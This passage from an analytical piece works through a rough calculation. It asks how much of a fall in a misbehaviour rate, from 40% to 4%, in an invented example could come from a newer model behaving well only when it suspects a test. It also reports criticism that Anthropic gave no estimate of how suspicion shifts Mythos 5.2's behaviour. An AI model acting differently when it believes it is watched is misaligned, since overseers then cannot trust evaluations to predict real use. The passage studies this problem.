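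As a rough calculation, suppose the newer model in the invented example behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and exactly like the older one otherwise. If it suspects a test in 43% of scenarios, its rate would be about 23%, down from the older model's 40%. That accounts for less than half of the drop to 4%. Suspicion alone could explain the whole drop only if the model suspected a test in 90% of scenarios.

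cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much suspicion changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can tell how much of a fall like the one from 40% to 4% would carry over to ordinary use.
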